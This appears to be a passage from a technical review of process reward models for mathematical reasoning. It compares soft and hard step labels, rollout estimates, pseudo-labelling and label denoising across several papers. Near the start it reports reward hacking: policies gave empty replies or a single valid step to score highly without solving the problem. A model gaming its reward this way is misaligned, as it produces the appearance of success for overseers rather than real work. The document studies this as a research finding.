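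The model did as well as supervised reward models at choosing among eight solutions, but this test hardly distinguished between the models. Its average accuracy over three benchmarks was 60.1%. A matching model trained on the human labels reached 60.0%, and eight other supervised reward models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 69.1% of problems, so all ten models chose a wrong solution for many problems where a correct one was available.

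Weaker policies left more room for improvement. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter policy, rose from 14.6% with one answer to 31.7% with 256 answers. For this policy, a tree search guided by the reward model beat majority voting by 6.9 points. With larger policies, majority voting was harder to beat and the same kind of search worked less well.

Reinforcement learning produced larger differences. The researchers trained three policies, one with rewards from an answer key, one with rewards from the supervised twin and one with rewards from the unsupervised model. The table gives the average accuracy over three benchmarks.

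| Policy | Answer key | Supervised twin | Unsupervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%, before collapse | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | collapsed too early to evaluate | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | collapsed too early to evaluate | 48.6%, before collapse |

The collapses were cases of reward hacking, in which a policy finds outputs that score well without solving the problem. Policies trained with the supervised twin learned to give empty or nearly empty replies, which the twin scored at about 0.65. With the unsupervised model, both Math policies finished training without hacking the reward, but Qwen2.5-7B began to hack it at about the 100th iteration by writing one correct step and stopping. For the equation |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that there were two cases to consider, and scored 0.99. Rewarding step correctness naturally allows this, because the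 one step is valid even though the solution is missing.

To find out why the two reward models failed differently, the researchers trained a third with the ordinary supervised method, but replaced the human labels with labels from the unsupervised model. Qwen2.5-7B still hacked this reward, but it wrote complete solutions as a single long step instead of giving empty replies. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method. The experiment did not compare soft and hard versions of those labels, so it does not show that soft labels caused the better results.

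### Using the scores of an earlier reward model

An earlier reward model's score for a step may not be usable as that step's label. In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) first trained a verifier by labelling every step of a solution 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They used a squared-error loss, for which the best prediction is the average label, as it is for cross-entropy. The verifier's score after a step therefore estimates the probability that the final answer will be right.

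A low score can mean that the step is wrong or only that the problem is hard. Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking at the relative change between consecutive scores:

Δ = (new score − previous score) / previous score

A fall of half or more in the score from one step to the next counts as an error, so that step and every later one get a 0. Suppose the scores after four steps are 0.80, 0.72, 0.30 and 0.45. The changes are −10%, −58% and +50%, so the third step gets a 0. The fourth step also gets a 0, even though the score partly recovers.

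A fixed cut-off of 0.5 on the scores would reject every step of a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time. With relative changes, a fall from 0.10 to 0.09 counts the same as one from 0.80 to 0.72. But relative changes are more easily affected by noise when scores are small, since a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is enough to mark an error. A valid step can also halve the success probability if it begins a difficult approach.

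The final label is hard because the size of the fall only determines which side of the threshold a step lands on. Falls of 51% and 99% therefore produce the same label.

To test the labels, Lu and colleagues looked for arithmetic errors, where the two sides of an equation did not match. With the threshold at a 50% fall, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.90. Requiring a 90% fall raised precision to 0.94 and reduced recall to 0.80. A program can check this kind of error without a verifier, and the test does not show how well the method finds faulty logic.

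Further training on the new labels raised the verifier's accuracy in choosing among five solutions by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on grade-school problems and 0.2 to 1.7 on competition problems, depending on the policy. A new model trained only on the converted labels scored 1.3 to 2.7 points below the original verifier on the grade-school problems. The researchers reasonably took this small gap as a sign that the new model had acquired most of the verifier's knowledge, but the conversion alone did not improve on the original scores.

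The stronger argument for the method is that labelling a competition solution took 273 tokens on average, compared with 21,626 for rollouts. Once the verifier is trained, the method also needs no answer key. Adding 7,000 generated problems without answers raised accuracy on the grade-school problems by another 1.6 to 2.1 points.

A teacher's scores can also soften labels that are already known. *DriveSuprim* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a self-driving system that chooses from 8,192 possible driving paths. A simulator grades each path on measures such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and the system learns to predict the grades. The researchers argued that hard labels make the system too sensitive to small differences near a safety threshold.

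The teacher is a running average of the student's own weights over the course of training. If y is the simulator's grade and s is the teacher's score, the soft label is

ŷ = y + clip(s − y, −δ, δ)

The clip function limits the difference between the label and the true grade to δ, which the researchers set at 0.15. If the true grade is 1 and the teacher's score is 0.95, the label is 0.95. If the teacher's score is 0.70 or 0.10, the label is 0.85. A path with a true grade of 0 can have a label of at most 0.15, so the teacher can never reverse the simulator's grade. The label would equal the true grade if δ were 0 and the teacher's score if δ were 1. The soft labels supplement the hard ones, which keep their own term in the training loss.

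The main results are scores on a driving benchmark that combines nine measures into a percentage.

| Version | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Teacher, δ = 0 | 86.8 |
| Teacher, δ = 0.15 | 87.1 |
| Teacher, δ = 0.30 | 86.8 |
| Teacher, δ = 0.70 | 86.5 |
| Teacher, δ = 1.00 | 86.6 |
| No self-distillation | 85.6 |

Removing self-distillation lowered the score by 1.5 points, but removing only the softness of these labels, by setting δ to 0, lowered it by 0.3. Most of the benefit must therefore come from something else. It may come from averaging the weights, since Yao and colleagues use the teacher, not the student, to choose paths after training. It may also come from a separate soft target, which moves the human driver's path up to one metre towards the teacher's choice. The 0.3-point difference could also be due to chance variation between training runs. If the pattern is real, it suggests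 that small corrections work better than large ones, because the two largest values of δ gave lower scores than the true grades did.

### Averaging votes and past labels

Self-training has no true grade to limit the teacher's influence, so a method needs another source of stability. *ConsistRM* uses the labels the model gave earlier in training. Its reward model compares two answers by writing a critique and naming the better one. A vote for the first answer counts as −1 and a vote for the second as +1.

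The model writes eight critiques for each pair, and the method averages their votes. It also averages the labels that the same pair received in earlier rounds, starting with one from the untrained model. The new label is the sign of the sum of these two averages. Suppose three of the eight critiques favour the second answer, which gives an average vote of −0.25. If three of the four past labels favoured the second answer, their average is 0.5. The sum is 0.25, so the new label is +1, which favours the second answer even though most of the current critiques favour the first.

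If the sum is zero, the pair has no effect on training in that round. Otherwise, a critique receives a reward of 1 for agreeing with the label and −1 for disagreeing. Critiques that agree with the label and closely resemble the others can receive an extra 0.1. Although the averages are soft, the final label is hard. The method also rounds the past labels it stores, so a vote of 5 to 3 can leave the same record as a unanimous one.

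An eight-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five preference benchmarks rose from 70.9% to 73.5%. Reinforcement learning on human labels reached 72.5%, and a method that used only the majority of the current votes reached 71.7%. Removing the past labels hurt accuracy most, lowering it to 70.4%, slightly below that of the untrained model, whereas removing the current votes lowered it to 72.3%. A model that learns only from its current votes can reinforce its latest mistakes, and older labels slow this down.

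Label accuracy rose from 80% to 91.5% over 320 training steps. In a separate test, the researchers removed pairs whose labels disagreed with the human labels and retrained the model. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 73.3%.

*ConsistRM* describes the method as training without human annotation, but the researchers used human labels to help select the data. They removed every pair on which the model agreed with the human label in all eight attempts, which left 12,098 pairs for the eight-billion-parameter model. Someone without labels could not apply this filter, although they could do something similar by removing every pair with a unanimous vote.

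### Keeping only confident predictions

A common alternative in self-training is to keep only predictions near 0 or 1 and round them. With cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.1, a step scored 0.97 would be labelled 1, a step scored 0.04 would be labelled 0, and steps scored 0.70 and 0.40 would get no label. If the model is reasonably well calibrated, most of the remaining labels are correct. However, the model gets no labels for steps with intermediate scores, where new information would help most. Training on the remaining labels also pushes scores that are already extreme further towards 0 or 1.

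Gan and colleagues used confident pseudo-labels of this kind as a baseline for their own method. The results below are for reward models with four billion parameters. Gan and colleagues had human step labels for a fifth of Lightman and colleagues' dataset, and a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. One other baseline used only the human step labels. Another also trained the score of the last step to match the outcome labels. The table averages the beam search results over three search widths.

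| Training labels | Beam search, MATH500 | Beam search, Gaokao | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 61.2% | 52.9% | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| With confident pseudo-labels | 66.1% | 53.2% | 66.1% | 61.8% |
| With outcome labels on the last step | 75.5% | 62.4% | 73.6% | 63.1% |

Pseudo-labels improved beam search on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, but barely changed it on Gaokao, a set of problems from the Chinese university entrance examination. They made best-of-N selection worse. Using outcome labels directly gave better results on every measure. Reinforcement learning with an answer key reached 63.0% without a reward model, and adding the reward model trained on pseudo-labels lowered that score.

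The best-of-N results are particularly poor. For four of the six policies tested, the selected solutions' accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of a single sample's, so the reward model's selections were in effect random. Training on rounded, confident predictions may have pushed most final scores so close to 1 that they no longer separated good solutions from bad ones, though the accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this. The results count against this way of using pseudo-labels, but they do not show that keeping the probabilities would have worked better, because Gan and colleagues' main comparisons do not include soft versions of the same pseudo-labels.

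Label smoothing is a milder option. *CMI-RewardBench*, a study of reward models for music, uses it when pretraining on pseudo-labels. Smoothing limits how extreme the student's scores become, but it gives the student no information about the teacher's confidence in each label.

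## Which works better in direct comparisons?

Four papers have trained reward models on soft and hard versions of the same rollout labels, and their results conflict. Two found soft labels worked better, and one found little difference. The fourth found hard labels worked better, but only after a judging model helped clean the data. All four used the lenient rule for hard labels, which marks a step correct if any rollout succeeds.

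### Two early comparisons

Before comparing reward models, Wang and colleagues checked the rollout labels against 160 steps of grade-school solutions that they had marked by hand. With four rollouts per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps. Adding more rollouts lowered this figure, which the researchers attributed to false positives.

Arithmetic supports that explanation. Suppose the policy reaches the right answer from a faulty step 5% of the time. The lenient rule marks the step as correct with a probability of 19% after four rollouts, 34% after eight and 96% after 64. The soft label averages 0.05 for any number of rollouts. In the experiment, too, soft labels came closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts rose, while hard labels did not.

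However, Wang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the better labels made no substantial difference to the reward model. They suggest that the hard labels were already accurate enough. The hand-marked steps came from easy problems, where validity and success probability mostly agree, so the 86% may not hold for harder ones.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer difference. Its system, OmegaPRM, uses binary search to find the first error in a solution. It samples eight rollouts from the midpoint. If any of them succeeds, the search moves to the second half of the solution, and if none does, it moves to the first half. A solution cut into 16 pieces therefore needs about four rounds of rollouts instead of 16. OmegaPRM also saves the rollouts and searches them for errors. With the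 same computation, it produced 75 times as many labels as sampling rollouts after every step.

The search uses the lenient hard rule, but it also records a success rate at each point it tests, and this rate is the soft label. In the paper's example, the soft labels are 0.25 after the fourth step, 0.5 after the sixth and 0 after the seventh. The corresponding hard labels are 1, 1 and 0.

Luo and colleagues trained reward models on 1.5 million labels for competition problems, excluding those too easy or too hard for the policy. The reward model trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of test steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. A third version, trained on preferences between alternative next steps, reached 64.2%.

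The main text calls the test set small but doesn't give its size or the source of its labels. If the labels came from rollouts, the test measured how well each model predicts rollouts, which would favour soft labels. With 200 test steps, each figure would have a standard error of more than three percentage points, so a gap of 6.8 points could easily be due to chance, though this would be unlikely with 2,000 steps.

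### The Qwen study

Zhang and colleagues, who develop Alibaba's Qwen language models, ran the most extensive comparison. For a preliminary trial, they collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and sampled six to eight solutions to each from models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. They sampled eight rollouts after every step. If none succeeded, they labelled the step 0 and removed all later steps. They trained three 7-billion-parameter reward models, one on the hard labels, one on the soft labels and one on Lightman and colleagues' human labels.

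| | Human labels | Hard rollout labels | Soft rollout labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, average of seven benchmarks | 64.9% | 65.5% | 64.4% |
| ProcessBench F1, grade-school problems | 68.2 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| ProcessBench F1, OlympiadBench | 50.7 | 17.9 | 18.1 |
| ProcessBench F1, average of four subsets | 56.5 | 40.2 | 40.2 |

Hard labels scored 1.1 points higher than soft labels in best-of-8 selection. Most of that lead came from three of the seven benchmarks, and the two versions tied on two others. None of the three models did as well as a majority vote, which reached 66.2%. On ProcessBench, the hard and soft versions had the same average and differed by at most 0.6 points on any subset.

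Both rollout-trained models did badly on hard problems, largely because they rejected correct solutions. They accepted at least 90% of the error-free solutions to grade-school problems but fewer than 30% of those to OlympiadBench problems. The model trained on human labels accepted 87% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions. One would expect this pattern if the rollout-trained models had learned to predict the probability of success instead of whether each step is correct.

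Such models can also fail to locate errors. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on Wang and colleagues' published rollout labels, it accepted 94% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions but located the error in only 7% of the faulty ones.

The researchers then filtered the 860,000 solutions that their judging model had reviewed, keeping the roughly 40% for which the judging model's labels and the rollout labels put the first error in the same position. A reward model trained on this subset did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judging model's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on unfiltered rollout labels.

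The main comparison of label types used reward models trained on hard and soft labels from two sets of data. The full set had 3 million samples, again with eight rollouts per step, and the filter reduced it to 1.5 million. The label type made little difference on the full set, but on the filtered set hard labels did substantially better on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench. Filtering improved the results for both label types. The paper gives these results as charts, without exact figures in the text.

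A further experiment varied the cut-off for hard labels on the unfiltered 3 million samples, from one success in eight to seven in eight. Results on both tests got worse as the cut-off rose, so counting any success worked best. This makes sense if the aim is to recognise valid steps. A valid step with a success probability of 0.3 gets the label 1 about 94% of the time if one success is enough, but only 19% of the time if at least half the rollouts must succeed. A higher cut-off can also remove more of each solution from the training data, as a later section explains. The experiment compared hard labels only with other hard labels, so it is not evidence against soft ones.

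Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models they released on filtered hard labels. The seven-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8 selection, 1.4 points above majority voting. It has since lost its lead on ProcessBench. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured its F1 at 72.2 and found that a model never trained on step labels did better on all four subsets, by 7.7 points on OlympiadBench and 9.2 on Omni-MATH. Evidently, a model can learn to find errors well without hard step labels.

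### MM-PRM

*MM-PRM* reached the opposite conclusion with school mathematics problems that include pictures. Its researchers started with 10,000 problems, half of them multiple-choice, and used OmegaPRM's search to produce about 747,000 step labels. The policy was an eight-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. They started the reward model as a copy of this policy and trained it for one pass through the data, using cross-entropy loss.

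For the test, the policy generated 16 solutions to each of 500 new problems, and the reward model selected one per problem. The researchers tried six ways of combining the step scores. Two of them use odds, p/(1 − p), which give extra weight to scores close to 1. Choosing at random would have given an accuracy of 33.9%.

| How step scores are combined | Soft labels | Hard labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
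| Lowest score | 37.4% | 36.8% | 0.6 |
| Average | 43.0% | 34.4% | 8.6 |
| Highest score | 43.4% | 35.6% | 7.8 |
| Product | 42.0% | 36.0% | 6.0 |
| Sum of log-odds | 43.2% | 33.8% | 9.4 |
| Average odds | 42.8% | 37.0% | 5.8 |

With 500 problems, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 points. The difference between two figures would have a standard error of about 3 points if the errors were independent, but the true value is probably somewhat smaller because both models were tested on the same problems. The 8.6-point difference for averaged scores, or 43 problems, is therefore unlikely to be chance, while the 0.6-point difference for the lowest score is only three problems. All six rows come from the same pair of trained models, so they are not independent experiments, and another training run could have given different results.

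The hard-label model was also very weak. Its best result was only 3.1 points above random choice, and with the sum of log-odds it did no better than chance. Something may have gone wrong with the hard labels or the training on them.

One possible reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the model's weights. The researchers tested several rates on their soft-label model and found that accuracy fell sharply above the best one. They reported no separate test for hard labels, which may need a different rate.

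Multiple-choice questions may have been a bigger problem, because a policy that has made a mistake can still guess the right option. With four options and eight rollouts, pure guessing succeeds at least once about 90% of the time, so the lenient rule would mark most of these faulty steps as correct. Their soft labels would average 0.25, low enough to distinguish them from steps that usually lead to the right answer. The paper doesn't examine this possibility, but comparing the labels on multiple-choice questions with those on other questions could test it.

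### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Comparison | Data cleaning | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No label filter | Performance as a verifier | No substantial difference |
| Luo and colleagues | Removed very easy and very hard problems | Classifying steps | Soft better by 6.8 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 million samples | None | Best-of-8 and ProcessBench | Little difference |
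| Zhang and colleagues, 1.5 million samples | Agreement with a judge | Best-of-8 and ProcessBench | Hard clearly better |
| *MM-PRM* | No label filter | Best-of-16 | Soft better by 0.6 to 9.4 points |

The loss function is one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues changed it along with the labels, using cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones. Both losses have the same best prediction, but training may approach it at different speeds. If the model's output passes through a sigmoid, the gradient of the squared error is

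dL/dz = 2(p − q) · p(1 − p)

The gradient of squared error keeps the factor p(1 − p), which cancels for cross-entropy. For a step labelled 0 that the model scores at 0.99, the gradient is about 0.02, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy. Squared error therefore corrects confident mistakes very slowly, which may have put the soft-label model at a disadvantage. This problem arises only if the output passes through a sigmoid, which the paper doesn't specify. But the two models apparently used the same two loss functions before filtering, when they did about equally well, so the difference in loss probably didn't create the later gap, though it could have enlarged it.

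The way step scores are combined may also have hurt soft labels in the best-of-8 test. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores in their main comparison, although they argue later in the same paper that scores learned from rollouts should not be multiplied. The problem is worse for soft labels than for hard ones. If s is the success probability, a model trained on soft labels learns s itself, while a model trained on lenient hard labels learns the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds:

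1 − (1 − s)^8

The hard-label score is already 0.94 when a step's success probability, s, is 0.3 and 0.996 when s is 0.5, so multiplying several such scores usually changes little. Suppose one solution has four steps with a success probability of 0.6 each, and another has eight steps at 0.7. The longer solution is more promising because its success probability is higher throughout. With soft-label scores, its product is 0.06, compared with 0.13 for the shorter one, so the reward model wrongly picks the shorter solution. With hard-label scores, the products are 0.9995 for the longer solution and 0.997 for the shorter one, so the reward model picks the longer solution, though by a tiny margin.

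The evidence on multiplying step scores is less clear than the theory. Zhang and colleagues report that using the last step's score works better for rollout-trained models, but the results in their appendix are not consistent. The last score was the best choice for only one of four such models when selecting solutions from the seven-billion-parameter policy, and for none with the larger policy. One of the four, Wang and colleagues' model, was trained on hard labels, so multiplying its scores should do little harm.

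In the main test in *MM-PRM*, multiplying soft-label scores gave a result only one point lower than averaging them. But with a different policy on OlympiadBench problems, multiplying gave 2.0% accuracy and averaging gave 15.3%, while random choice would have given 5.2%. A comparison that uses only one way of combining scores can therefore be badly misleading. Still, ProcessBench does not require combining scores, and hard labels also did better there after filtering.

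A mismatch between the labels and the benchmark explains some of the results. Best-of-N counts a correct final answer even if the reasoning is faulty, so it suits a model that predicts success, whereas ProcessBench tests whether a model can find invalid steps. Zhang and colleagues compared sources of labels on both tests and found opposite rankings. In best-of-8 selection, rollout labels scored 65.9%, the judge's labels 65.3% and human labels 64.9%. On ProcessBench, human labels scored 56.5, the judge's labels 46.5 and rollout labels 40.1.

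*MM-PRM* found that soft labels worked better, which fits this pattern because it measured only final answers. Hard labels worked better in best-of-8 selection after filtering, which does not fit the pattern unless multiplying the scores caused the advantage.

Filtering is the most convincing explanation for the Qwen result, because it is the only thing that changed between the tie and the clear win for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues think noise in the unfiltered labels hid the difference. But the filter also changed what the hard labels mean, as the four-step solution from the first section shows. Its rollouts succeeded 8, 6, 1 and 0 times out of eight, so its hard labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The filter keeps the solution only if the judge also finds the first error at step 4. If the judge finds it at step 3, the filter discards the whole solution.

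In the filtered data, every hard label therefore matches the judge's verdict, so the hard labels now mark whether each step is correct, with the rollouts as a second check. The soft labels for the same solution are still 1, 0.75, 0.125 and 0. The judge and the rollouts both treat step 3 as valid, yet its soft label is almost the same as that of the faulty step 4. A model trained on these soft labels would need a cut-off below 0.125 to accept step 3, but on an easier problem, where the policy often repairs its mistakes, a faulty step could score well above 0.125.

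*SCAN* (2025), another paper on cleaning rollout labels, classifies the released Qwen model's training data as a mix of rollouts and knowledge distilled from a stronger critic. If so, the filtered comparison was between hard labels from a judge and soft labels from a policy's success rates, so it tested the source of the labels as much as their softness.

Filtering does not always favour hard labels. Soft labels did better when Luo and colleagues filtered by difficulty, which does not check whether any step is valid. Other filters compare one set of rollouts with another. In *Athena* (2025), for example, keeping only the steps on which a weak and a strong policy agreed gave labels that were 94.1% accurate on a sample of 50 problems.

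A fairer test of soft and hard labels, which none of the four comparisons ran, would train one model on the judge's probabilities and another on the same probabilities rounded to 0 or 1. It would use the same loss function for both models and evaluate them on both ProcessBench and best-of-N, with several ways of combining scores for best-of-N.

### Correctness or success probability?

Part of the dispute is about what a process reward model is. In a footnote, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that some researchers use the term for a value function, which estimates the probability of success, while the paper uses it for a model that judges whether steps are correct. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also separates correctness-based from value-based reward models, and puts both hard and soft rollout labels in the value-based group. Researchers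 could therefore agree on every experimental result and still disagree about which label is right, because they want the model to do different things.

Zhang and colleagues want the reward model to judge whether each step is correct. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so a label that reflects what might happen later adds noise. If many valid steps have labels below 1, the model learns a less sharp distinction between valid and faulty steps. They add that eight rollouts give only a crude estimate of success, and that the benefit of running more may not justify the extra compute. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* similarly describes correctness as an intrinsic property of the step.

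If the goal is to find errors, the argument about valid steps is sound, and the poor ProcessBench results of rollout-trained models support it. But it counts against hard rollout labels as well as soft ones, because both depend on what happens after the step. Before filtering, the two kinds of label were equally poor at finding errors, so rounding the success probability was not enough to make it a measure of correctness.

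The argument about crude estimates is weaker, because rounding does not always reduce the noise. It does when the success probability is 0.5, where the soft label has a standard error of 0.18 and the lenient hard label is 1 more than 99% of the time. But at a success probability of 0.1, the soft label has a standard error of 0.11, while the hard label is close to a coin toss, with a 57% chance of being 1. Valid steps on hard problems often have success probabilities in this range.

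*MM-PRM* argues that a success rate contains useful information about how difficult the problem is, how critical the step is and how uncertain the policy is. The paper warns that a hard cut-off could misrepresent a sound step whose success rate is low.

That warning applies to high cut-offs, but not to the lenient rule the experiment used. If one of eight rollouts succeeds after a sound step, the lenient hard label is 1, which is correct because the step is sound, while the soft label is the success rate, 0.125. If none succeeds, both labels are 0. The soft label is better only if the reward model is supposed to predict success.

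Information about the problem's difficulty is also of little use in best-of-N, because all the candidates are attempts at the same problem and a hard problem lowers all their scores. Information about which attempt is closer to a solution is more useful. On a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, for example, a step that raises the success probability to 0.6 is much better than one that leaves it at 0.1. The lenient hard label would usually be 1 after the better step, but more than half the time it would also be 1 after the other. The gain in *MM-PRM* more plausibly comes from this difference between candidates than from problem difficulty.

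The two sides are closer on step-by-step search. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple version, in which the policy proposed eight candidates for each next step and the reward model kept the one it scored highest. Their released seven-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 63.5%, only one point above a majority vote over eight complete solutions. They suggest that the most clearly correct step may not be the one that leads to the answer, and that success probability is especially suited to search. They propose combining the two kinds of score in future work.

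## Does softness protect against wrong labels?

A rollout label can be wrong by chance, because eight rollouts are a small sample. This random error shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. A label can also be wrong because the policy's success rate is a poor guide to whether the step is valid, and more rollouts would not remove that systematic error. Soft labels affect the two kinds of error differently.

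### Random error

If a policy succeeds from a step with probability s, the soft label from K rollouts has a standard error of

√(s(1 − s)/K)

With eight rollouts and s at 0.5, the standard deviation of the soft label is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. The table compares this noise with how often each hard-label rule gives a 1.

| Success probability | Standard error of the soft label | Hard label is 1, any success counts | Hard label is 1, at least half must succeed |
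|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 57% | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 98% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 99.6% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Rounding removes the noise when the success probability is far from the cut-off. At a probability of 0.9, the soft label usually falls between 0.75 and 1, while both hard labels are almost always 1.

Near the cut-off, rounding turns a small error into a flipped label. At a success probability of 0.4, one lucky rollout can raise the count from three successes to four, which raises the soft label by only 0.125 but changes the strict hard label from 0 to 1. The lenient rule is least stable at 0.083, where the label is 1 half the time.

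Random errors in soft labels also cancel out across steps that the reward model cannot tell apart. For 100 such steps with a success probability of 0.1, the average soft label has a standard error of about 0.01, while the lenient hard labels still average about 0.57.

### Borrowing rollouts from the next step

In *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the random error without running more rollouts. They prove that the success rate M/K has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate based on the K rollouts alone, so a better estimate needs other information.

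Their method, ComMCS, labels a step using rollouts from both that step and the next. A policy's chance of success before it writes a step is the average of its chances after each step it might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. So if the policy that runs the rollouts also wrote the solution, rollouts from the next step give information about the current one. The new label is a weighted average of the two success rates. For example, if four of eight rollouts succeed from the current step and six of eight succeed from the next, a weight of 0.9 on the current step gives a label of 0.525.

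The best weight depends on how much the next step changes the success probability. Suppose the probability is 0.5 now and the next step typically changes it by about 0.1. Equal weights then reduce the standard error from 0.18 to 0.13. If the next step instead moves the probability to either 0 or 1, equal weights increase the standard error to 0.27. ComMCS therefore picks a weight for each step. The reward model predicts a histogram of success probabilities after the next step, and the method searches for a weight that lowers the estimated variance. In a simulation, eight rollouts with ComMCS gave estimates about as precise as ten without it.

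The method cannot help when every rollout fails. It estimates the variance from the label, so a label of 0 gives an estimated variance of 0, which no weighting can lower. The label therefore stays at 0 even if the next step looks promising.

Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 180,000 solutions, with eight rollouts per step. They started from either a DeepSeek or a Qwen model, each with seven billion parameters. The table gives best-of-N accuracy on MATH500, averaged over three runs. All four versions used soft labels.

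| Training method | DeepSeek, N = 32 | DeepSeek, N = 128 | Qwen, N = 32 | Qwen, N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 23.0% | 24.4% | 28.6% | 30.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 23.6% | 25.8% | 28.4% | 31.4% |
| Histogram | 23.6% | 25.0% | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| Histogram with ComMCS | 25.8% | 26.6% | 29.0% | 31.8% |

ComMCS helped the DeepSeek version but made almost no difference to the Qwen one. In beam search, however, it added 0.8 points for DeepSeek and 1.4 for Qwen.

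The ablations make it doubtful that lower variance explains the whole gain. A fixed weight of 0.99 on the current step reduces the variance by only about 2%, yet it raised the DeepSeek version's best-of-32 accuracy from 23.6% to 25.2%. With narrower histograms, the gain from ComMCS at N = 128 fell from 1.6 points to about half a point. Some of the differences probably come from variation between training runs.

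### Right answers from wrong steps

More rollouts give a more precise estimate of a step's success probability, but that probability does not measure whether the step is valid. A faulty step can look valid because the policy can repair it, and a valid step can look faulty because the policy can fail later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives an example of each systematic error. The faulty step treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37, and a reward model trained on ordinary rollout labels scored it at 0.89. The valid step correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, but the same reward model scored it at only 0.40.

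To measure how common such errors are, the researchers compared lenient hard labels with human labels from Lightman and colleagues' test set. They generated the rollouts with seven Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The labels matched the human ones on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, compared with the 86% that Wang and colleagues found on grade-school problems. The 32-billion-parameter model's labels were slightly less accurate than the smallest model's (63.1% against 65.5%). A stronger policy fails less often after a valid step, but it also corrects more mistakes.

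Soft labels have the same bias. If the policy repairs a certain kind of mistake 60% of the time, the soft labels for those steps average 0.6 no matter how many rollouts there are. Averaging over similar steps does not help either, because their errors are all in the same direction.

In the first of the paper's two correction stages, a judging model reads each rollout that reached the right answer and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. Suppose three of eight rollouts reach the right answer, all after correcting the step. Its hard label changes from 1 to 0, and a soft label would change from 0.375 to 0. If only two of the three correct it, the lenient hard label stays at 1, while a soft label would fall to 0.125. The researchers used hard labels, so they did not test whether this finer adjustment helps.

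In the second stage, they train a reward model on the corrected labels and use it to revise them. The model's score replaces the label when the two differ by more than a threshold, which is 0.3 in the first round, then 0.2 and 0.1. A step labelled 0 but scored at 0.85 is relabelled 0.85, while a step labelled 1 and scored at 0.95 keeps its label throughout. The final set therefore mixes hard labels, where the model agrees, with soft labels, where it disagrees.

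The researchers justify this by arguing that few wrong labels remain after the first stage, so when the model and a label strongly disagree, the label is more likely to be wrong. Their measurements give this argument limited support. For the combination of policy and judge that produced the training data, the first stage raised agreement with human labels from 66.5% to 69.3%, which leaves almost a third of the labels wrong. The second stage also cannot correct a mistake that the reward model has already learned.

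Even so, the results improved considerably. The table shows results for seven-billion-parameter reward models trained on 128,000 solutions, with best-of-8 accuracy averaged over four benchmarks.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | OlympiadBench errors located | Error-free OlympiadBench solutions accepted | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rollout labels | 30.4 | 12.6% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
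| After the first stage | 44.3 | 22.5% | 61.2% | 74.7% |
| After both stages | 57.4 | 35.8% | 60.5% | 75.9% |

(The accuracies reported for the middle row imply an F1 of about 47, which does not change the order.) The policy scored 72.7% with a single answer, so selecting answers with the uncorrected reward model was worse than not selecting. The fully corrected model only matched majority voting, at 75.8%.

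The paper presents the second stage as a remedy for valid steps with low labels, but on OlympiadBench the share of error-free solutions that the model accepted hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement there came from locating more errors. On Omni-MATH, the share accepted rose modestly, from 55.7% to 61.9%. The experiment has no version with the revised labels rounded to 0 or 1, so the gain may come entirely from correcting the labels rather than from keeping them soft.

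### Softening only the labels near an error

*SCAN* examined where rollout labels go wrong, using the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, for which people had marked the first error. Each of four models generated eight rollouts per step and also attempted every problem 16 times. The paper calls a model's success rate on a problem its "self-confidence", although this measures performance, not stated confidence.

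On problems that a model rarely solved, its rollout labels tended to place the first error too early, because the model failed even from valid steps. A strong Qwen model's labels placed the first error too late mostly on problems the model usually solved, where it could repair mistakes. A weaker Llama model's late placements were spread more evenly across problems. Labels were most accurate on problems that the model usually solved, and when they missed the first error there, they usually placed it slightly too late.

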